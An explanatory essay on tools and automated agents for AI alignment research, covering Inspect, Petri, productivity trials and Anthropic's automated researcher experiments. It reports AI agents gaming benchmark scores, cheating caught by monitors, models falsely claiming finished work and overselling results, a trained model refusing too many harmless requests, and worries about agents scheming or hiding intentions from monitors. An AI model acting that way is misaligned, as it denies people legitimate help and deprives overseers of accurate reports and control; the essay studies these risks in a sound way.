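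Suppose a researcher wants to know whether language models are more likely to endorse a bad idea when the user claims to be an expert. If she starts from scratch, she has to write code to connect to each company's models, which differ in the order and format of messages they accept. She then invents situations, such as an engineer proposing an unsafe bridge, and creates any documents the model will need. She runs the conversations, reads the transcripts, decides how to score them and adds up the results. If the models can run code, she also needs a sealed-off environment where they can't do damage.

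Inspect, a free toolkit that AISI released in May 2024, provides the connections, the sealed environment, the record-keeping and the scoring software. The researcher still has to write the situations and decide what counts as a bad answer. If someone has already written a suitable test, she may find it in Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 evaluations. Its maintainers say in a funding request on Manifund that people would otherwise have to use unmaintained research code from separate projects.

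Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool, built on Inspect, that automates more of the work. The researcher describes the situation in ordinary English. An AI agent called the auditor then plays the user and invents the files and software that the tested model sees. If the model refuses a request, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Another AI model, the judge, scores every transcript on 36 qualities unless the researcher chooses her own. She then reads the transcripts that look most interesting.

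If a model does give in to experts, she may want to know what changes inside it. An interpretability library such as TransformerLens lets her record and alter a model's internal values with a few lines of code. She could copy some of those values from a conversation with an expert into one with a novice and see whether the answer changes. But she can only do this with a model she can run herself.

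These tools make much larger experiments possible. In a pilot study, Anthropic tried 111 instructions on 14 models, using five models as auditors. That came to 7,770 conversations, far more than a small team could write and read by hand.

A person still has to notice when an experiment run with Petri has gone wrong. Anthropic tested whether models that discovered wrongdoing at a fictional company would report it on their own initiative. The auditor sometimes asked leading questions, such as whether any authorities should know, which instead tested whether the model would take a hint. Some models also tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. They may have been reacting to how the story was told, so a count of their reports would have been a poor measure of their ethical judgement.

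A flaw in a shared tool can affect every team that uses it. If 20 groups rely on the same auditor and judge, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The same is true of ten papers that all rely on one theory, a hypothetical case described by Bowkis and colleagues. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own company, so important results are worth repeating with a different judge.

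### How widely researchers use the tools

More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, according to AISI, up from just over 50 in its first year. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, runs its evaluations on a platform built on Inspect. Apollo Research abandoned its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, saying that Inspect had features that would take months to build. Apollo's switch is better evidence of Inspect's usefulness than the number of contributors, because Apollo already had a working framework and still made the effort to switch.

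Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has now handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see its results as independent of any AI company.

But neither AISI nor Anthropic gives a measured time saving in these announcements. Apollo's "months" is an estimate of work it avoided, and Anthropic's claim that Petri lets researchers test ideas "in minutes" leaves out the time to think of a good test and check the results. The developers could measure the saving by having each newcomer build two small evaluations, one with the tool and one without, in random order. Independent reviewers could then check whether the evaluations that were built faster were as good.

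### What shared cells and mice did for biology

Biologists have shared research materials for much longer, and economists have measured some of the effects. A biologist who wants to build on a published experiment often needs the same cells or microbes. The original laboratory may be slow to send them or may send the wrong ones. Researchers found that dozens of cell lines widely used in the 1970s were contaminated with HeLa, a vigorous line, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research.

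Biological resource centres store such materials, check their identity and supply them to anyone qualified to use them. In *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2010) studied what happened when materials moved into the largest centre, the American Type Culture Collection. The centre might attract materials already becoming popular, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so Furman and Stern used cases in which whole collections moved for reasons unrelated to demand, often years after the papers describing the materials were published.

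They compared citations to those papers before and after the move, allowing for each paper's age and the calendar year. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports that they studied 108 such papers and 108 similar ones whose materials had not become easier to get. Citations rose by between 57% and 135% after the move, depending on the method used. The rise was about 116% for papers in lesser-known journals and 70% for those in leading ones, perhaps because scientists had trusted papers in lesser-known journals less until the centre checked the materials.

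Citations are an imperfect measure, and some of the new ones may have replaced citations to papers about other materials. Still, the timing of the moves makes this much stronger evidence than reports from satisfied users. The evidence also suggests that both checking and distributing a shared resource matter, which is a reason to pay people to maintain evaluations after their authors move on.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) examined what happened when some genetically engineered mice became cheaper for academics to use and required less paperwork. DuPont held patents on two methods of engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics who wanted to use these mice had to buy costly licences and report to the company every year. In 1998 and 1999 the NIH reached agreements with DuPont that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee. The agreements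 did not cover mice made by a third method, knock-out, so those mice could serve as a comparison.

*Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (American Economic Association, 2016) linked 2,171 kinds of mice to the papers that first described them. After the agreements, papers on Cre-lox and Onco mice drew more citations from scientists and institutions that had not used those mice before. The citing papers also covered more new topics, while topics in research on knock-out mice continued to narrow. Scientists did not create fewer new Cre-lox or Onco mice, even though weaker patent protection could have reduced the reward for inventing them.

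One explanation is that an expensive licence makes sense for a laboratory with an established line of research, but not for an outsider who only wants to try an odd idea. Easier access may therefore increase the variety of research as well as the amount. More variety would be especially useful in alignment, where constant contact between researchers can make their work more alike.

### Access to models and computing power

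Many alignment experiments use a trained AI model the way biomedical experiments use a lab mouse. Anyone can pay to converse with the leading commercial models, but outsiders usually can't examine their internal workings or retrain them freely. Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. The only team that failed was the one limited to conversing with the model.

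Researchers outside the companies can use open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that determine the model's behavior. Running and retraining these models still takes computing power. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for training such models (Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026)). MATS offers fellows on technical projects up to $16,000 of computing a month, so the largest Tinker award would cover about three months at that rate.

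The company suggested several questions that researchers can't answer just by talking to a model. One is whether training a model on a narrow, harmful task makes it misbehave more widely. Another is whether safeguards still work after somebody deliberately trains the model to ignore them. Retraining makes causes much easier to identify because researchers can change one thing and see what happens.

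Researchers have to apply for credits and the company decides who gets them, so credits are less open than the arrangement for mice. They also don't pay salaries or give access to rival companies' secret models. If a problem appears only in the most advanced systems, extra experiments on open-weight models might not reveal it.

### Trials with experienced programmers

The people running these experiments increasingly have AI assistants to write the code. Between February and June 2025, METR tested how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they wanted to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. There were 246 tasks, according to Domenic, one of the participants. Tasks took 19% longer on average with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers overestimated the benefit by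 about 40 percentage points, so they must have thought AI was making them faster.

That result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved a great deal. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero.

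METR considers even these figures unreliable. Many programmers refused to take part because it meant doing half their work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore probably missed many of the people and tasks that benefit most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to work without AI. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but it can't say by how much.

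METR (2026) also tried a cheaper method that didn't require anyone to give up AI. It analysed 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without help, and METR compared this with the time the staff spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold.

This is unusually direct evidence from an organisation that does safety research, but METR calls it a "soft upper bound". The AI model tended to overestimate how long people would have taken. Staff also used AI for things they would not otherwise have done, such as building nice-to-have tools. If a tool takes an hour to build and would once have taken ten, the saving looks like nine hours, even if nobody needed the tool.

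### A company that tried to double its output

Anthropic has surveyed its staff about how much AI speeds them up. In METR (2026)'s survey of 349 technical workers, answers depended heavily on the question's wording. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew how badly participants in the first trial had misjudged themselves. METR recommends that companies ask about value, and that they ask managers more often than they ask the people doing the work.

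The share of code that AI writes is an even less direct measure. AI writes almost all of the research code on Leike's team at Anthropic, yet the managers he polled saw only a modest gain. Records from another company show a similar gap between the share of code AI writes and the increase in the work people finish.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (changes to a program that the team has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, and output per active developer was 2.09 times its early-2025 level.

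He and colleagues estimate that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure, after allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Two stricter methods put the average effect of starting to use AI at only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They think these methods understate a benefit that grows as people use the tools more. But developers chose when and how heavily to use AI, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

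The typical pull request became larger, so the developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Output rose by 44% in newer codebases and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% rise was too small to distinguish from no effect. Alignment researchers often write new code for each experiment, so their work may be more like the newer codebases. But monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. An independent researcher would find this harder to afford than a software company with no limit on AI use would.

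Review became a bottleneck. The company's pull requests about tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. AI systems reviewed most of the changes instead. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is somewhat reassuring, although this measure misses code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

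Something similar may be happening in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that human review tended to decline as signs of automation increased. The review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes than for others. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it.

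### Why more code brings fewer extra results

An accepted change is still only a step towards software people can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. With all the tools together, developers saved 180% more changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and released 30% more software.

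The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair because only the first figure includes the most autonomous agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that these agents can't release software, so Demirer and colleagues did not estimate their effect on releases. Without those agents, the increase in saved changes was 140%, still far more than 30%.

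Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate how easily at 0.25, on a scale where 0 means that extra code is useless without more human work. If code and human work carry equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, a single stage looks like this:

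output = (½ × *C*^−3 + ½ × *H*^−3)^(−1/3)

Here *C* is the amount of code and *H* is the human work of testing and reviewing it, and both start at 1. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and even an unlimited amount would add almost nothing more. This is similar to the limit on overall speedup when a tool speeds up only part of a project, and the losses build up over several successive stages.

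People also have to want the software that is released. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps became more common in three of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones.

An alignment researcher who can run ten experiments in the time one used to take may get a similarly small benefit, because she still has to choose and interpret them herself.

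## AI systems that do alignment research on scored problems

Anthropic has also tried having AI systems choose experiments and interpret the results. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction. The company published two experiments with such agents in 2026, in April and August. In both, the agents scored far higher than the human researchers they were compared with. But both experiments used problems that a computer can score, and the agents had advantages that the people didn't.

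### Learning from a weaker teacher

The April experiment was on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong system with a weak overseer. Collin Burns and colleagues had studied this problem in 2023. A small model stands in for the human overseer and labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a larger model learns from those labels. Ideally, the larger model learns the intended task without copying the mistakes.

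Performance gap recovered measures how close a training method comes to this ideal:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here *teacher* is the small model's accuracy, *student* is the larger model's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and *ceiling* is the larger model's accuracy after training on the correct answers. With a teacher at 60%, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, for a score of 0.75. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that copied its teacher's every answer, including the mistakes, would score 0.

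Because the score is a share, it doesn't show how big the gap was. If the teacher gets 78% right, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 79.5%, the score is still 0.75. The score also averages over all examples. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) describes how a strong model can be confidently wrong on examples in its teacher's blind spots, which overall accuracy may not show. These examples matter most for oversight, because a human overseer would miss the same mistakes.

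### Nine agents in April

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, such as training the student only on labels the teacher was confident about. Their best result was 0.23.

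The researchers then ran nine agents, each using Claude Opus 4.6. Every agent had its own sealed-off environment, the researchers' code for the earlier methods, and a server that scored its predictions. The agents could read each other's findings on a forum and copy each other's code. The researchers gave each agent a short, vague starting direction and otherwise left it alone. Within five days the agents reached 0.97. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 including computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

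People can still follow the agents' methods. One method, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. Another, which scored 0.78, estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example, partly from the student's predictions. It then corrected the labels, retrained the student and repeated these steps. Some directions worked even though Wen and colleagues had expected them to fail. They also report that checking the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with them would have, but they give no figures.

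If the two people worked eight hours a day for seven days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents could start from the researchers' code and invent new methods.

The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. An agent that tries many variants and keeps the one with the highest score is selecting partly for luck, so 0.97 probably overstates how good the best method was.

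### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, in which the student judged whether solutions to mathematics or coding problems were correct. They could adjust a method's settings but not change how it worked. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about double the best human-tuned result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's initial guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

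The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's training systems. The improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* described this as the winning method losing its effect in production.

That criticism may be too strong, because the top method may not have had a production trial. Anthropic's summary also says that the researchers tried the most effective method, but the more detailed report by Wen and colleagues identifies the method tried as the label-correcting one, which scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect the trial failed because they asked the model only for a forced choice between two replies, which gave them too weak a signal for correcting labels. This is a guess until somebody tries a better way of asking. For now, the April experiment provides no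 evidence that the agents could improve a commercial model.

Even a perfect method for learning from a weak teacher might not solve the problem of transfer. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines what happens when a model learns preferences from one set of examples and then has to judge a different set. It splits the resulting loss of accuracy into two parts:

total loss = loss from the change of setting + loss from the weak teacher

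Suppose a model trained on correct answers from the new setting would score 80%, one trained on correct answers from the old setting would score 70%, and one trained by a weak teacher in the old setting would score 69%. Ten of the 11 points lost come from the change of setting and one from the teacher. In the paper's tests, the weak teacher added 1.15 points of loss with the simplest training method and 0.23 with a method called ANCHOR. Much of ANCHOR's remaining loss came from the change of setting. A high "performance gap recovered" score on the original tasks therefore gives limited reassurance to people who want to oversee an AI system on tasks unlike those they trained it on.

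### Ten kinds of misbehaviour in August

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents the more varied job of finding training methods to reduce deception, flattery and eight other failures. The agents used benchmarks that Chen and colleagues had assembled.

Four AI agents first surveyed the literature and wrote up each published method as a short recipe. Five research agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the same failure in parallel. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, searched the web, and chose a method to try. An AI monitor checked the agent's code and blocked any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a more capable model. The agent then trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. The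 rounds continued for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

Chen and colleagues made the scores harder to manipulate than they had been in April. Agents handed in a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they never saw the test questions. The hidden benchmark tested for the same kind of failure in a different setting, and it was stored in a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read. For example, in the power-seeking problem, the agents worked on a model's behaviour in one set of games, and the hidden benchmark used other games.

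Before training anything, each agent also had to write a short paper that explained its method and why it should work, and cited at least five earlier works. The system then froze the text and later published it alongside the score, so the agent could not change its explanation after seeing the result. The Cogitate Consortium published its plan before analysing its data for much the same reason. Freezing the text lets readers confirm that the explanation came before the result, but it doesn't show that the explanation is right, since a method can work for reasons its inventor never thought of.

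Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. For deception, the winning method closed 82% of the gap in the main run. That method trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly. The agent added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, which were meant to teach the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything a user wrote. The best human idea for deception used the same basic approach.

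### What the capability check missed

Chen and colleagues checked general ability with tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. They rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for one of these scores fell entirely below the interval for the original model. With 200 or 300 questions per test, this usually meant they rejected a method only if a score dropped by more than 11 to 13 percentage points.

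For all ten failures, the winning model got worse at following instructions. In five cases, its score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one drop could be chance, but if the training had no real effect, the probability of ten drops out of ten would be about one in a thousand. The true odds are less extreme because some runs started from the same model. Even so, the methods probably did some damage. Chen and colleagues write that their check rules out a collapse in ability but does not certify that ability is unchanged.

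The version of the paper on Anthropic's website has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The preprint leaves out "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". Its abstract also describes the methods as "largely preserving" general capability, while Chen and colleagues wrote only "preserving" in the earlier Anthropic version. The preprint's wording fits the results better on both points.

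### The comparison with 28 researchers

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The participants had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The researchers turned each idea into code and trained the target model with it three times. On all seven failures, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

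The human researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not improve them. This was a serious handicap because an idea could score zero for failing on one benchmark. An agent could see which benchmark was responsible and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison of people and agents.

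The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and chance varied each score with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average. The real bias could be larger or smaller, but it favours whichever side makes more attempts.

On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the agents' best results from several runs, while the 20% is the average for all the proposals by six researchers. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. Whether this means a relative 20% or 20 percentage points, the best researcher closed between 60% and 71% of the gap without seeing a score.

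A fairer test would give both sides the same number of hours and the same feedback. Each side would then submit one final method, and the researchers would score both methods on a benchmark that nobody had used before.

The agents would probably still be much cheaper. Each cost about $4 an hour in AI model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The $4 excludes the cost of the computers that trained the models, so it can't be compared with April's $22, which included it.

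### Whether agents need different starting points

Several copies of an AI model given the same problem may all try the same thing. In April, Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine agents without assigned directions. The agents soon settled on a few approaches, especially training the student on its own predictions. They progressed more slowly than the first team and finished with a lower score, though it was still almost three times the human result.

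The assigned directions were very brief. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes one in *Import AI 454* as "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". Unsupervised elicitation means drawing on what the strong model already knows without giving it labels. Clark says proposing directions was the only meaningful role people played, but people also prepared the datasets and decided how to score the results.

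During development, Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse with more detailed guidance, both when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps and when they had to choose from specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of those ideas sounded good but failed in practice.

In August, human ideas made no clear difference. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that each started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own, and the two groups did about equally well. They then tested whether a variety of ideas helped. Teams of five agents tried to make a model resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Seven teams had no human idea, seven had one idea shared by all five agents, and seven had five different ideas. The teams without human ideas did slightly better, but the differences could have been due to chance.

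Both studies measured variety with Shannon entropy. If *p* is the share of methods that belong to each family, such as filtering the data or changing the training objective, then:

variety in bits = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The Shannon entropy of a team's methods is 0 bits if they all belong to one family and 3 bits if they are spread evenly over eight. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with a shared idea at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, which is the entropy of a team with 92% of its methods in one family and 8% in another.

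The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain why directions helped only in April. The August agents began with a survey of published methods, and for several of the failures, one of those methods already worked fairly well. On flattery, 98% of the methods agents proposed used one published technique, training a model on its own non-flattering answers. When a good method is already known, agents lose little by all using it. In April, the best earlier method had scored only 0.23, so the agents needed something new.

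The guidance also differed. Each agent got a vague hint in April, but in August each got a complete proposal and instructions to carry it out faithfully before changing it. April's result is also less certain, because Wen and colleagues compared only one team of each kind, and the agents in a team shared their findings. If the first team found a good idea early by luck, all its agents would have benefited.

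Chen and colleagues also tried forcing agents to be original in two extra runs, where an AI judge rejected any method that wasn't surprising enough. The winning methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks as those from the ordinary runs. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the more original method was much safer on power seeking but less safe on flattery.

On this evidence, assigning agents varied directions is most worthwhile when no published method works well. Giving nine agents nine different hints takes almost no effort, and a whole approach is more likely to go unexplored on a problem where nobody has made much progress.

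### A weaker model that trained a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also tested an agent on a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, and could create training examples but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It used only about 2,400 examples.

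This is more encouraging than the production trial in April, because the agent improved a model more capable than itself. But Chen and colleagues made the final comparison using Petri, the same auditing tool whose score the agent was optimising. The score also covers only the ten failures the agent was working on, whereas Anthropic's full training has to address many others. They also did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which commercial models usually undergo. Anthropic calls the agent's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment procedure, but the two were not designed to achieve the same thing.

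### When a higher score is not a better method

In both experiments, agents sometimes found ways to raise their scores without doing the task any better. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of the tricks their agents used, and when they fixed one weakness, the agents found others. In August, Chen and colleagues had AI monitors read the records of all 1,601 methods, and the monitors caught cheating in 39 (2.4%). Chen and colleagues reported none of those 39 as results. The monitors could have missed other cases, and Anthropic warns that future models may be harder to catch because they may not reveal their intentions in their written reasoning.

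Evaluators therefore need to judge a final method on data the agents could not use to improve it. A slightly different test may not be enough. In April, some methods that relied on accidental patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on other problems of the same type, because those contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

An agent can also follow every rule and still produce a bad result. In another August experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to make a 32-billion-parameter model safer in ten ways at once. A score of 20 could mean that the model had closed about a fifth of the gap in each area. The highest-scoring submission got 48, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed got 21.6 and barely met the limit on refusals. Of the 73 submissions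 they rejected, 69 had this problem. They caught it because they had planned to check for it, but they would have missed a side effect they hadn't expected.

Past a certain point, a higher benchmark score also seemed to bring little extra safety. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues took methods from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking and tested them in Petri's simulated conversations, where a lower score means safer behaviour. On prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the top method 2.1. On deception, the top method did no better than the middle one. With only four methods tested for each failure, the pattern could be a coincidence. If it is real, much of the agents' later work raised scores without making the models noticeably safer.

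Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. This seems right for the problems they studied. Before using a benchmark in August, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers. With at least four sets of tests for each of ten failures, that is roughly 2,000 items, not counting the benchmarks they rejected. Neither experiment's write-up gives the hours people spent on this preparation, and the hourly cost of an agent doesn't include it. Somebody would have to do the same work for each newly discovered failure before agents could start on it, and Bowkis and colleagues' worry about unnoticed errors still applies wherever no one can write a reliable test.

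## AI systems on alignment questions that cannot be scored

The agents in Anthropic's experiments always had a score to improve. Nobody can write a scoring program for the most important question in alignment research, which is whether the next AI system will be safe to use. Many researchers hope that AI agents will help answer it anyway. When researchers gave agents two open-ended research questions in 2026, the agents did the engineering well but the research badly. A larger worry is that better agents could make mistakes nobody notices.

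### How each generation would help align the next

Bowkis and colleagues sketch a plan that resembles several others. A company starts with a model that can do experimental alignment work, and confirms that it isn't scheming, that is, pursuing a hidden goal. Many copies of this model then work with human researchers on a slightly more capable successor. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the successor is to be scheming. If people trust the estimate and it is low enough, the company deploys the new model, which then helps assess the next one.

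People would do less with each round. At first they would choose the research directions and decide what the results mean. Later, agents would invent their own methods and measures and write more and more of the safety assessments. The remaining people would follow the work by reading reports, as a funding body does with its grants.

Using AI systems for alignment research is attractive because nobody then has to align a superintelligence directly. Leike (2022) argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that people only need a system that can make more alignment progress than they can. The system could be narrow, cut off from the internet and imperfectly aligned, as long as people discard any work they can't rigorously evaluate.

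But the safety assessment has to be right for every generation of models. If each assessment has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations is about 40%.

Bowkis and colleagues ask what happens if the agents aren't scheming and the research looks convincing but is wrong. They set aside the cases where the plan fails because the agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a solution and everyone knows it.

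### Why people might miss the mistakes

According to one argument, human approval can't train AI agents to make the judgements that a safety assessment requires. The assessment has to be accurate as well as reassuring, and producing one involves fuzzy tasks that people get wrong in systematic ways, such as deciding how far a test result from a small model applies to a larger one. Agents trained on human ratings of this work learn the raters' mistakes. Later corrections may come too late in alignment, so agents would have to make these judgements well the first time.

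People make such errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why they would be harder to spot in AI research:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that people rarely make, so reviewers may not think to look for them.
- Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to make the same errors.
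- Agents can produce far more papers than people can read carefully.
- A solution for superintelligence might depend on arguments that people cannot follow at all.

The last reason concerns systems that don't exist yet. The others could already apply, and the first seems the most serious because it follows from how developers train models. Some evidence also supports the concern about volume. At the software company that doubled its output with AI, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes as the volume grew.

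Current models produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI systems overselling their work and playing down problems in ordinary use, mostly on larger or harder tasks. These cases show that agents make errors worth worrying about, but people caught all of them, so the cases don't show how many errors get past reviewers.

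### When ten results count as one

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is right. Suppose researchers start with even odds that a new model is safe, and then get ten reassuring results, each twice as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. Each independent result doubles the odds:

odds of safety = 1 × 2^10 = 1,024 to 1

That leaves less than a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe. But if all ten results depend on the same flawed method, so that the other nine were bound to come out well once the first did, they count as only one result. The odds are then 2 to 1, which leaves a one in three chance that the model is unsafe.

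Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Say there is a 10% chance that a theory behind all ten papers is wrong, and that if it is, an unsafe model would pass the tests as easily as a safe one. Then:

odds of safety = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,024) ≈ 9.9 to 1

A hundred more papers of the same kind could not raise the odds above 10 to 1, because the doubt about the theory would remain. Researchers in this position would learn more by testing the theory than by having agents write another one of these papers.

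This is easy when everyone knows what the papers share. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on each other even if every pair is independent. The links can also change suddenly. Many papers might assume that a model cannot deliberately influence its own training. If a new model learned to do that, all of those papers would fail together.

An agent could pick a few key papers for people to combine, but then people would have to trust its choice. Safety engineers sometimes use a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that records how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Such a network could help with alignment evidence too, but only for dependencies somebody has thought to draw.

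### Carlsmith's case for automating experiments first

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks developers can start with the research that is easiest to check. He distinguishes normal science from conceptual research by how people evaluate the work, regardless of the kind of thinking that went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test it with mathematics and observation.

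He proposes automating experimental alignment research first, then using huge amounts of it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, and physicists from other specialities could try to reach those results with the model's help. If they succeeded, their method for checking the model's work might also help people judge research beyond their own expertise. Experimenters could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helped people find the ones they had missed on their own.

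Carlsmith also separates judging a piece of work from judging whoever produced it. A detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing one. Similarly, people could trust research they can't fully check if they had good evidence that the AI system behind it was trying to get things right. Such evidence is a useful defence against sabotage, but it helps less against the errors that concern Bowkis and colleagues, because an AI system with no hidden goal can still have learned mistakes from the people who rated it.

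The two sides partly agree. Carlsmith concedes that a safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues expect the worst errors in that step. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can, without major conceptual advances, make this judgement for the first AI system that matches top human researchers. This seems reasonable for a system whose work people can still read. His argument gets weaker with each later generation, unless the experiments on checking have worked by then.

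### Whether checking is easier than producing

Leike's optimism depends on the more general claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. It is easier to compare smartphones than to build one, for example, and a football crowd can tell who is winning without being able to play. Leike thinks the same is true of research. If it is, people can speed up alignment research a great deal by leaving most of the production to AI systems and concentrating on evaluation.

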